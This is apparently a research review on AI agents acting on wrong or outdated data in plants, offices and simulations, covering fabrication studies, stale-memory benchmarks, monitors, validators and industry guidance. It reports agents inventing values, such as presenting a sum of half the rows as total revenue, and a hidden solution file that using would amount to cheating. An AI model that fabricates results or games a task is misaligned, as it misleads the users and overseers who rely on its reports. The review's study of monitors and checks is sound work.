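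The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication. In one case, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. When the computer refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. The figure for partial data probably understates the problem, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the result was of a kind that the fault couldn't degrade.

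Kaynar and colleagues interfered with the same calls but varied what they returned, to separate the effect of the content from that of the fault. Agents produced fabrications in 35.2% of runs when the calls returned partial data, 19.8% when they returned an empty result and 16.0% when they returned a refusal. Agents can calculate a plausible total from half a table, but a refusal contains no figures to add up.

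The agents usually accepted faulty data when they first received it. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Repeating it more often would not have helped, because the test software returned the same kind of damaged result each time. Agreement between two such results would have been no better evidence than agreement between the two regulators in Lawrence. Asking for the number of rows in the full table would have been a better check, because a partial table would have fewer rows than that.

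In this study, the models fabricated in 17.3% of runs when they reasoned in writing and 25.6% when they did not. When the data were partial, the rates were 38% and 52%. Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice less may not contradict this, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning steps from a model and graded its final answer, while Kraishan compared two versions of a model and counted stated objections. A model may leave a bad value out of its answer without commenting on it. The evidence supports letting an agent reason before it acts, but not choosing a reasoning model to get more errors reported.

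Instructing agents never to invent values reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction worked when the tool had returned an error message. When the tool had returned partial data, the fabrication rate was 40%, slightly higher than without the instruction, presumably because the agents didn't detect that they were inventing values.

### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents. Once an error message had appeared, it reviewed each step and could send the agent a correction, for example to stop repeating a call that would always fail. Before the agent submitted its answer, the system also made up to four checks:

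1. A program looked for the answer's main values in the tool results, and objected if none of them was there.
2. If the answer contained no value to check, the system asked the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, a program repeated the calculation from the rows that the agent had retrieved.
4. The monitor checked that the answer addressed the question that the user had asked.

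The agent could revise its answer once after an objection. Most of these checks use ordinary programs because an earlier version, which prompted the monitor to judge whether an answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models improved most. Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps.

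The improvement was smallest for partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor began its step-by-step review only after an error message, and it never intervened in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The final checks compared the answer with what the tools had returned, so they would pass a correct sum of half the rows. At San Bruno, such a monitor could have caught an agent inventing a pipe type, but it would have accepted "seamless" because that matched the database entry. Only evidence from outside the database could have shown that the entry was wrong.

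### Beliefs that a later event has overtaken

In these two studies, the agent received wrong data during the task. An agent can also hold a belief that was once correct and then read something that implies it no longer is. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios about the users of a personal assistant. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day. Months later the user mentions having broken a leg, without referring to the bicycle. The researchers placed both remarks in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three kinds of question:

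- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise takes the old belief for granted, for instance by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- A practical request mentions neither fact but depends on the current one, such as a request for this week's commuting plan.

In half of the results, the later remark concerns the same fact as the earlier one. For example, a user who lived in Seattle sets up electricity and water for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the later remark changes a different fact that affects the first, as the broken leg affects the commute.

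| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, linked fact | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, linked fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| False premise | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Practical request | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average of the nine ordinary models, 55.2%. The others included smaller GPT and Gemini models, Llama 3.3, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, and several of their developers have since released newer models. The large drop for questions with a false premise would matter in a control room. An operator who asks how far to lower the signal to close a valve is assuming that the old type of valve is still installed. A model that could identify the type correctly if asked directly might still calculate the signal without correcting that assumption.

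The tests also covered software that stores an agent's memories and retrieves the relevant ones. LightMem, the best of the existing programs, found the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the agent still answered 56.1% of those wrongly, so retrieval was not the main obstacle. On questions with a false premise, the agent failed in 99.0% of the cases where the new evidence was available. LightMem often found the old entry that new evidence contradicted, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. The others stayed in memory alongside the new evidence.

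Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a program that settles such conflicts when the new information arrives. It looks for older entries that the information might affect, including entries about other subjects, and marks each as current, out of date or unresolved. With GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, it raised the average score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false premises. On practical requests it scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any such program. Asset registers could use the same principle. If a job sheet reports a new valve, the software would update the valve's entry and mark the old flow settings as unresolved.

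Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The expected inference is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday. An assistant should probably ask, because revising its records on this evidence could introduce new errors. The scores for linked facts may therefore understate how sensibly the models behaved.

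### Evidence that agents see but don't use

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between seeing information and using it, though they tested helpful information instead of wrong data. They hid the complete solution to each task in the agent's working environment, usually as a file named solution.sh, and recorded whether the agent came across it and whether it then opened, ran or requested it.

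| Set of tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | Under 7% |

In 97.5% of AppWorld runs, gpt-oss-120b saw a notice that one command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used the command in only 0.5%. The other models were GLM-4.7 and further-trained versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. None is among the newest.

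A model might ignore such a file because using it would look like cheating, so the results don't necessarily show that it failed to notice the file. But some other findings are hard to explain this way. When gpt-oss-120b saw a solution on Terminal-Bench, it used the solution in 18% of cases with a low reasoning budget and 46% with a high one. On software repairs, giving agents a special editing tool as well as the command line made them less likely to use what they found. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the agents fall back on learned routines for the tool and examine their surroundings less.

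For an agent in a plant, the equivalent would be an unexpected job sheet in the same folder as the register entry. These experiments suggest that putting the sheet where the agent will see it isn't enough, although they didn't test whether an agent would use it to question a register. Telling the agents to explore first improved their results by about 2.6 points on the original tasks. So instructions can help an agent find useful information, even though Kraishan's shorter instruction to check results didn't help agents detect bad values.

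### An old map of a changed place

A stale belief becomes more dangerous when the agent has to move through a physical space. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) simulated such a space as a grid of 64 squares. Each square was either safe ice or a hole, and stepping into a hole ended the run. The agent had a stored note about every square. They then turned some ice into holes and some holes into ice, which made about nine of the notes wrong. The agent could see the whole current grid at every step.

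The table gives the share of runs that ended in a hole when the agents received the current grid as text. In the last column, the model first compared its notes with the current grid and deleted those it judged out of date.

| Model | No notes | Old notes | Notes after the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
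| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o was far safer with no notes than with notes that were mostly correct. When it used the old notes, its fatal runs averaged 8.5 steps and its successful ones 14.5, which suggests that it followed the notes straight into the new holes. GPT-4o is an old model, and Qwen3.6-Plus was hardly affected, so this weakness isn't inherent to language models.

Deleting the old notes prevented many deaths but not all. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a perfect list of stale notes to delete, it did no better than with its own list. Most of the remaining problem was apparently in how it chose its steps, since it still walked into holes visible on the current grid. These agents were making reasoning errors as well as acting on a wrong model.

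The format of the evidence also affected the scores. The researchers scored the search for stale notes from 0 to 1, with deductions for missed notes and false alarms. When the current grid was given as text, GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and GLM all averaged above 0.88. When the same grid was given as a picture, Qwen still scored 0.887 but GLM scored 0.067. GLM marked about 5% of its "safe" notes as stale whether the picture showed ice or a hole, so the picture barely affected its judgment. Its explanations were still fluent, but they described squares wrongly. A company that wants an agent to check its register against photographs would therefore have to test that ability separately from the agent's ability to read text.

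This experiment can't show when records are worth keeping. The agents could see every hole, so the notes told them nothing useful, and deleting all the notes was often the safest choice. An agent that manages buried pipes can't safely delete its register, because it can't see the pipes and the register may be its only source of information about them.

### Rules that change without notice

The notes in the grid experiment were wrong about the state of a square. Equipment can also start to behave differently while every recorded state is correct (the fifth kind of divergence in the table about the water company's valve). *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can detect a changed rule. Each of its 256 episodes simulates a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. The agent sees a series of cases, each described by several measurements, and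 chooses one of four actions, from the mildest to the strongest.

A hidden rule determines which action is best. The agent can test cases it designs to discover the rule, and it receives a score after each batch of real cases. Partway through the episode, the rule changes without an announcement. One measurement stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses. The agent can discover this through new trials or from its falling scores.

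The researchers tested eight models on a scale where random choices would score 0 and perfect choices 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, 8.1. The top two models are recent, though their developers have since released newer ones.

For the six models that had learned something useful about the first rule, the score fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, these models still scored 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. The researchers also asked the agents to describe the rule before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes overall, 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B.

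The agents were better at learning that a different measurement mattered than at learning that a familiar one now had the opposite effect. They identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and identified the reversal but missed the replacement in only 4.1%. The new valve on the water main is an example of a reversal, because it opens when the old one would have closed.

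When the researchers forced agents to run trials before every batch, the average number of different trials rose from 34 to 54 per episode, but the score fell by 2 points. The choice of trials seems to matter more than the number. Agents that repeated trials from before the change tended to identify it better, especially Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol. A different result in a repeated trial shows that the rule has changed, whereas a surprising result in a new trial may only mean that the agent had never fully understood the old rule. These are correlations, so the better agents may also have been better at choosing what to repeat. In real equipment, noise would make a single repeated trial less conclusive.

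Wang and colleagues also tested how much the change lowered scores by running the agents without it. Average scores rose by 6.2 points. When the change remained but agents could look back at all the earlier cases and their results, scores rose by 9.4 points. The second gain is larger, so much of the difficulty was in gathering evidence. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which did worse with the extra information and ran far fewer trials, apparently because it relied on old cases that the change had made misleading.

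### Industrial maintenance benchmarks

Tests that use simulated pipes, grids and offices are far from industrial practice. Benchmarks for maintenance agents come closest, but their tasks mostly assume that the data is correct.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed mainly at IBM, gives agents 141 tasks about equipment such as the chillers that cool a data centre. The tasks use real records, including 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air-handling units, and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. An agent might have to find a sensor, forecast power use or decide which repairs to combine in one maintenance visit. GPT-4.1 completed the most tasks in the main comparison, 65%. Llama 4 Maverick, which like GPT-4.1 is now an old model, rose from 59% to 66% when the researchers let its specialised sub-agents ask the main agent for clarification.

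The records contain gaps and flat stretches, which Patel and colleagues deliberately left in. They attribute these mainly to normal operation, such as seasonal shutdowns, "rather than sensor faults". Technicians often logged work orders after the event, so the dates don't always match the sensor data. An agent therefore has to handle untidy records, but the tasks described don't include a planted register error or a broken sensor for it to report.

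A test can even reward an agent for trusting a sensor. One task is to forecast the power consumption of Chiller 9 for the coming week. The recorded power was exactly 0.0 for six days, and the expected answer is that the chiller wasn't running, so there is too little data for a forecast. That is probably right, but a dead power meter would also give 0.0, and an agent that pointed this out would go beyond the expected answer. The agent could settle the question by checking the benchmark's other sensors, which include the chiller's run status, its water temperatures and the amount of heat it removes. If the chiller were removing a megawatt of heat while the power meter read zero, the meter would have to be wrong.

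*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes a later, larger version of the benchmark, with 467 tasks in six areas. Failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents or combining several sources. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) includes an example of the feedback given to competitors, in which an agent retrieved the right data in 63.6% of its tasks and invented content in two of 11. Data counted as right if the agent's values matched the database, so an agent could score 100% on this measure even if the database itself was wrong.

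Later benchmarks test other parts of the work:

- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) has models recommend a repair after a sensor reading has triggered an alarm rule. It takes the triggered condition as given, so a false alarm from a bad sensor is outside the test.
- *PHMForge* (2026) gives agents 39 tools for diagnosing machinery and predicting failures, and tests whether they use them correctly.
- *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) extends AssetOpsBench with generated tasks, and checks that they comply with diagnostic standards and that agents can solve them with the tools provided.
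- *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) has agents look for the cause of abnormal readings in a simulated appliance. The cause is a fault in the appliance.

An agent with all of these useful skills could still order a repair for a working machine because its temperature sensor had drifted.

None of the studies in this section connected a language model to real machinery, planted a wrong record or a faulty sensor, and compared the agent's actions with the ground truth. AssetOpsBench comes closest because it uses real recordings, but its agents query a stored copy and can't change anything in the machine room. Patel and colleagues also report more than 90% correct answers on 42 tasks from a system in live use. A domain expert verified those answers, which shows the system was useful but not that it would have noticed a wrong record. The AI-run shop and café affected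 physical things, but nobody planted errors there under controlled conditions.

It is hard to predict whether agents would do better or worse in a real plant. They could check more instruments and ask a technician, but most of these tests allowed neither. However, the researchers planted errors in a large share of runs, while a dangerous error in a plant may be one reading among thousands of correct ones, so false alarms would be a bigger problem. Existing recordings would be enough for a first test. Researchers could set Chiller 9's power readings to zero for a week when it was running, leave its temperature and flow data unchanged, and mix that week with real shutdowns. An agent would pass if it reported the dead meter and did not flag the real shutdowns as errors.

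## When an agent should check, flag or stop

An agent could easily detect a dead power meter on a chiller by reading a few other sensors, but a company may have to close a road and dig to check a buried valve. Nobody can inspect everything an agent relies on, so the agent needs rules for when a physical check is worth the effort and what to do when nobody can settle a doubt in time.

### When a check pays for itself

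Let p be the chance that the record is wrong, d the chance that the check reveals the error, L the loss that the agent then avoids, and c the cost of the check. A physical check pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose that acting on the wrong valve type would cause $500,000 of damage, and that a site visit costs $2,000 and reveals 90% of errors. The visit pays if p is above 2,000 / (0.9 × 500,000), or 0.44%. The water company should therefore send someone even if 99.5% of such records are correct. (The rule also covers targeted stock counts. If a count costs £1 and each packet of tea earns 50p, counting the tea after two quiet days pays if the shelf would otherwise stay empty for two more days.)

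d depends on the kind of error. Looking at a valve shows how far open it is, but not how it responds to a signal. If a visit would reveal only 1% of the errors that matter, it is worthwhile only when p is above 40%. Reading a second instrument on the same dead pipe, as in Lawrence, has a d of about zero, so it isn't worth doing.

An agent should run cheap checks first. A database query that costs $1 and reveals 30% of errors is worth its cost at almost any error rate. If the probability of an error, p, is 1% and the query finds nothing wrong, p falls only to 0.7%, so the site visit is still worth its cost.

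The error rate, p, is the hardest number to obtain, because few companies have inspected a random sample of their assets. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.44%, a company would need about 670 inspections without finding an error. Most companies will not have that evidence, so they will rarely be able to justify skipping the check before an action with this much at stake.

### How old a record can get

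Suppose that an inspector has just confirmed a record, and that changes in the world overtake such records at a steady rate of 10% a year. After t years, the chance that the record is stale is

p = 1 − e^(−0.1t).

It reaches 0.44% after about 16 days. The limit changes with the loss, if the visit still costs $2,000 and reveals 90% of errors.

| Loss from acting on a wrong record | A check pays when p is above | Time since the last check |
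|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 44% | 5.9 years |
| $50,000 | 4.4% | 166 days |
| $500,000 | 0.44% | 16 days |
| $5 million | 0.044% | 39 hours |

The company needs to visit the valve only when an action with $500,000 at stake is due and the last check is more than 16 days old. The same entry can be recent enough for one action and too old for another, so a single maximum age for all records makes little sense.

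The formula leaves out entries that were never correct. If 1% of new entries are wrong, p is above 0.44% on the first day, so the company should verify an entry before its first high-stakes use. The San Bruno record needed this check because it was wrong from the start. Changes also don't happen at a steady rate, so the agent should raise p as soon as a job sheet mentions work on the valve, whatever the date of the last inspection.

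Communications engineers have two measures for how outdated a monitor's information is. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, define both. The older one, age of information, is t − U(t), where t is the present and U(t) is the timestamp of the newest update received. It keeps growing even if nothing has changed and the monitor is still right. A simple count of errors has a different weakness, because it gives a machine that has been overheating for a minute the same penalty as one that has been overheating for an hour. Maatouk and colleagues therefore proposed the age of incorrect information. In its basic form it is zero while the monitor is right, and otherwise

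t − V(t),

where V(t) is the last time the monitor was right.

Suppose an inspector confirmed the valve's entry 200 days before the Wednesday when the pipe burst. The age of information that night was 200 days, but the age of incorrect information was only one day, because the fitter changed the valve on Tuesday. Without the fitter's visit, the two ages would have been 200 days and zero. An agent can work out the age of information from a timestamp. It can't calculate the age of incorrect information without the ground truth, but it can estimate an average. If entries change at a rate of 10% a year, a record has been wrong for an average of 18 days after one year without a check and 68 days after two, so doubling the interval almost quadruples the expected time in error.

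The newer measure suits harm that builds up, as in the overheating machine. In some versions, the penalty grows exponentially or starts only after a tolerable delay, which would fit the ventilation of a slowly changing room. For a single command to a valve, what matters is the chance that the record is wrong at that moment. A register entry can be wrong for a year without harm if nobody uses it.

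### Choosing which sensor to read

Chiariotti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Push-Pull Medium Access for Digital Twin Alignment and Low-Latency Anomaly Reporting*, proposed that an agent with many sensors and limited radio capacity choose which to read by suspected drift, rather than by the time since each was last read. Their scheduler keeps a probability distribution for the state of each group of sensors. It picks the sensor whose reading should most reduce the expected drift or the uncertainty about it, recalculates, and repeats until the available slots are full. It reserves other slots for sensors to report anomalies without waiting for a request.

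The researchers simulated 80 sensors in groups of four. When some sensors in a group changed state several times as often as others, the scheduler cut the average age of incorrect information, compared with reading the oldest first, by almost 40% with few slots and by more than 20% with many. When all sensors were equally likely to change and there were many slots, it gained almost nothing. Using both kinds of slots, the full system reduced drift by 20–30% with the same guarantees for anomalies, or cut the worst anomaly reporting times by 30–70% with the same limit on drift.

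The scheduler's model of how things drift can also be wrong. In another simulation, the scheduler lost its advantage when that model included less than a fifth of the true random variation, or when it left out almost all of the effect that the sensors' readings have on each other. Reading the sensors with the oldest data first was the method least affected by the second error. A cautious agent could choose sensors mostly by suspected drift, but set a maximum age for every sensor's data in case its drift model is wrong.

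### Re-checking just before acting

Even an accurate reading can become outdated while the agent is deciding what to do. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The risk depends on how fast the fact changes. A price that changes once a minute on average has a 15% chance of changing within ten seconds. For a valve record with a 10% chance of becoming outdated each year, the chance in ten seconds is about 3 in 100 million. Re-checking just before acting is therefore most useful for facts that change quickly, or for plans that wait weeks for someone to carry them out.

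Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. In 56 of them, an agent could read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it had not changed. They combined pairs of tool calls into single operations, so that the language model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. An automatic detector caught at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences, and only 14% in the plans that the agent itself produced. Rewriting users' requests to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53. Together, the measures reduced the share of runs that contained a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%.

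Agents that operate a web browser have a longer gap, since they often think for several seconds about a page that keeps changing. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on nine artificial and five real websites. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. All ten agents bought at the higher price. Seven also clicked on the wrong thing when the layout changed, mostly because they aimed at a position on the screen. The other three avoided this error by selecting the page element itself, but this method didn't help when the element stayed in place and its meaning changed.

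The researchers then added a validator to one of the agents. The validator records changes to the page during planning and checks them immediately before each action. If it finds a relevant change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. All 14 cases produced an error without the validator, but none did in ten runs each with it. A written warning to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The validator added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds.

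This is strong evidence that a check built into the software works better than an instruction. But the score counts only prevented errors, so a program that cancelled every action would also score perfectly. Jiang and colleagues note that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can cause unnecessary alerts. The validator also treats a lack of recorded changes as a sign that nothing is wrong. In a plant, a frozen sensor feed would pass that test, so the agent should also require a fresh timestamp.

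Another kind of check belongs after an action whose result is unclear. If a command times out, the equipment may or may not have carried it out. An agent that repeats "close the valve by 10%" may close it by 20%. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a program that sits between the agent and its tools and handles such cases:

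1. It waits briefly and checks whether the intended result is present.
2. If it is, the program reports success and doesn't repeat the command.
3. If it isn't, the program sends the command again with the same identification number, so that the receiving system can recognise a duplicate.
4. If the evidence is unclear, the program waits and checks again.

They tested it with one small language model on two simulated office tasks. The table gives the results at the highest fault level, with 25 runs per task and method.

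| Task and outcome | Retry without checking | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Activating a customer: correct final state | 64% | 100% |
| Activating a customer: duplicate actions | 72% | 20% |
| Recording an invoice: correct final state | 96% | 100% |
| Recording an invoice: duplicate actions | 76% | 20% |

In the invoice task, the final state was nearly always correct even though most runs without the check had repeated an action, so the final state alone is a poor measure. In a separate comparison, agents that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for those that checked and then retried and 58% for those that retried without checking. Most of the benefit apparently came from the check. For physical equipment, commands that are safe to repeat, such as "set the valve to 40%", would also help.

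All these methods re-read a digital model. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their check fails if the data it reads is outdated. Even if the water company's program had looked up the valve again a millisecond before sending the signal on Wednesday night, it would have found the old type. Re-reading shortens the time between reading and acting, but only a measurement that doesn't pass through the register, such as the read-back used on the railway, can show whether the register matches the installed valve.

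### When most flags are false

Checking can produce so many false flags that people start to ignore them all. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, 0.5% of them based on wrong data, and that its test flags 90% of the wrong data but also 5% of the correct data. It raises 45 correct flags and about 498 false ones, so only about 8% are correct. If operators tire of the flags and follow up only one in four, they will catch about 23% of the actions based on wrong data instead of 90%.

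A target for false alarms can hide this problem. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley (2026) list a "false positive rate" below 5% as a success criterion for monitoring in *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto*, a set of rules from an industry group, the Digital Twin Consortium. If this means that the agent objects to fewer than 5% of correct data, a system could meet the target even if more than 90% of its flags were false. If it means that fewer than 5% of the flags are false, the agent in the example could object to only about 0.02% of correct data. The two readings differ by a factor of about 200, and Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley don't say which they mean. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries avoid this problem in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) by telling operators to compare false alarms with the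 base rate of real ones.

But a flag that is usually false can still be useful. The chance of an error is 0.5% overall, but 8% for a flagged action and about 0.05% for an unflagged one. For the site visit described earlier, checking a flagged action is worth the cost if more than about $27,000 is at stake, while checking an unflagged one is worth it only above about $4.2 million. The company can therefore use the flags to decide where to send its inspectors, even though they will usually find nothing wrong.

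Operators still need fewer, more reliable flags. If the agent interrupts people only for the tenth of actions with the most at stake, they see about 54 flags instead of 543. The share of flags that identify real errors stays at 8% if errors are equally common in high-stakes and low-stakes actions, but checking a second source can raise it.

| Test | Real flags | False flags | Share that are real | Errors missed |
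|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 45 | 498 | 8% | 5 |
| Confirmed by an equally good, independent test | 41 | 25 | 62% | 9 or 10 |
| Confirmed by a test with the same faults | 45 | 498 | 8% | 5 |

The independent test removes 95% of the false flags but misses four or five more errors. The agent can run this test automatically before it interrupts anyone. A second language model that monitors the agent but reads the same register belongs in the table's last row.

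The response can also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, the agent can log its doubt and go ahead. If it can limit the damage, it can take a small trial step and compare the result with its prediction. It needs to hold the action and call a person only when the possible damage is large and no simpler test has settled the question.

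### What a flag should contain

At Machynlleth, the failed signalling software briefly displayed "unknown exception" in an empty equipment room. An operator could have done little with that message even if someone had seen it. CISA's guidance says that false alarms should be rare and that alarms should come with context and lead to action. For the valve, a useful flag would have four parts:

| Part | Example |
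|---|---|
| The claim in doubt | Valve 17 closes when its signal falls. |
| Its source and age | The asset register, in an entry from March 2019 that nobody has confirmed on site since. |
| The conflicting evidence | At 11:41 p.m. the program lowered the signal from 60% to 58%, and the flow rose from 20 to 23 litres a second. A job sheet from Tuesday mentions work on this valve. |
| The action held | Lowering the signal to 20%. The signal is back at 60%. |

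The source and age help the operator judge how far to trust the claim. If three databases agree because they copied the same accounting record, as PG&E's survey sheets and GIS did, the flag should count them as one source. The evidence should include the readings, because an operator who sees only "possible data mismatch" has to investigate from the beginning or trust the agent. Naming the action that the agent is holding back shows what is at stake and prevents the operator from assuming that the agent has already dealt with the pressure.

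The operator also needs to know how long they have to act. If the pressure will reach the pipe's limit in 15 minutes, a site visit that takes an hour will be too late, and someone has to choose a safe action before the doubt is settled. The flag should go to a person who can take that action. In 2018 the gas controller in Columbus noticed the alarms within minutes but had no way to close a valve in Massachusetts.

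### When stopping is dangerous

Holding an action is safe only if the physical system can wait. The pressure in the water main keeps rising while the program waits for an answer, and a drone that switches off its motors in mid-air falls. Suppose that stopping costs S, whether or not the record is wrong. If the agent has no better option, it should stop when

p × L > S.

If an agent has an 8% chance of making a $500,000 error, it should stop if stopping costs less than the expected loss of about $40,000. If stopping would cut off the water to a hospital, the agent may do better to continue in small steps while somebody checks.

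Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, warn that an abrupt halt can leave equipment in an undefined or unsafe state. The Consortium's manifesto therefore sets out five levels of operation:

1. The agent works normally.
2. It has less autonomy, and people supervise it more closely.
3. Only rule-based automation runs.
4. People operate the equipment with advice from the agent.
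5. People have full manual control.

CISA similarly advises operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control.

Such a ladder helps when the AI's reasoning has failed. It may not help when the data are wrong, because a simpler controller can depend on the same data. The gas regulators in Lawrence failed this way, though they were about as simple as a controller can be. If the water company's fallback program also looked up valve 17 in the register, it would open the valve when trying to close it. A fallback should not rely on the fact in doubt, so the company could close a different valve further up the main, or install a relief valve that a spring holds shut until the pressure gets too high. Manual control also has limits. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment without it.

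### The Consortium's rules and official guidance

The manifesto contains ten "laws" for industrial agents, several of which would help when a digital model is wrong. Agents may propose actions but not carry them out directly, and a separate layer must validate each proposal. Agents must respect physical constraints such as the conservation of mass and energy, which could expose a meter that contradicts the others. The system must also save the complete state behind each decision so that investigators can replay it, including with a corrected record.

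The central safeguard, however, is a validation layer that compares a proposal with the digital twin, which the accompanying post calls the "single source of truth" for policy updates. Any error in the twin therefore carries over into validation. The manifesto also requires that identical states always produce identical validated actions, but the software takes its state from the records, so a wrong record would produce the same wrong action every time.

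The zones that set how freely an agent can act share this weakness. The agent may act alone in a green zone, must notify a person in a yellow zone, and must leave the decision to a person in a red zone. The platform that runs the agents manages the safety limits, so an agent can't loosen its own limits. But on Wednesday night, a platform that relied on the register could still have classified the command as green, because it would have predicted that the valve would close.

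These rules give little attention to ordinary data errors. The manifesto has only one line requiring data quality and a traceable origin. The five main threats it lists are contaminated software, malicious entries in the knowledge base, hidden instructions, drift in the AI model and manipulation of several agents at once. It recommends cryptographic signatures for knowledge sources, which prove who supplied an entry but can't prove that it is true. The water company could also have answered yes to all five questions in the post's checklist for companies while its register was wrong. Those questions are about reproducing decisions, enforcing constraints, validating actions, keeping audit trails and updating policies.

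The manifesto's target for the most autonomous stage, human intervention in less than 5% of cases, could discourage flags. The agent in the example flags 5.4% of its actions, so it would miss the target if every flag went to a person, and the easiest way to meet the target would be to raise fewer flags. The manifesto also calls for at least 15 days of continuous operation on site before acceptance. With 1,000 records and a change rate of 10% a year, only about four would become stale in 15 days, so a company would have to plant stale records to find out how its agent handles them.

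In a later post for the Consortium, Johnson (2026) puts more weight on fresh data. Johnson argues that synchronisation at a specified frequency and fidelity distinguishes a digital twin from a static model, and that "an AI agent reasoning about a snapshot is not reasoning about an operation." Such synchronisation would shorten the delay in the data, but not for facts that no sensor measures, such as the type of the valve.

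CISA's guidance is more helpful against errors of that kind. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Where AI changes the control logic directly, it suggests using a reading from another sensor as a point for a person to step in. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. However, its advice on data quality is mostly about the data used to train AI models, and companies don't have to follow any of the guidance.

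Neither document measures how much its requirements or advice reduce accidents, and neither limits how old a record may be before an agent has to check it. The Consortium could add such a limit to its zones. An action would then count as green only if someone had confirmed the records behind it recently enough, given the damage the action could do. For the valve in the example, that would mean within the past 16 days.
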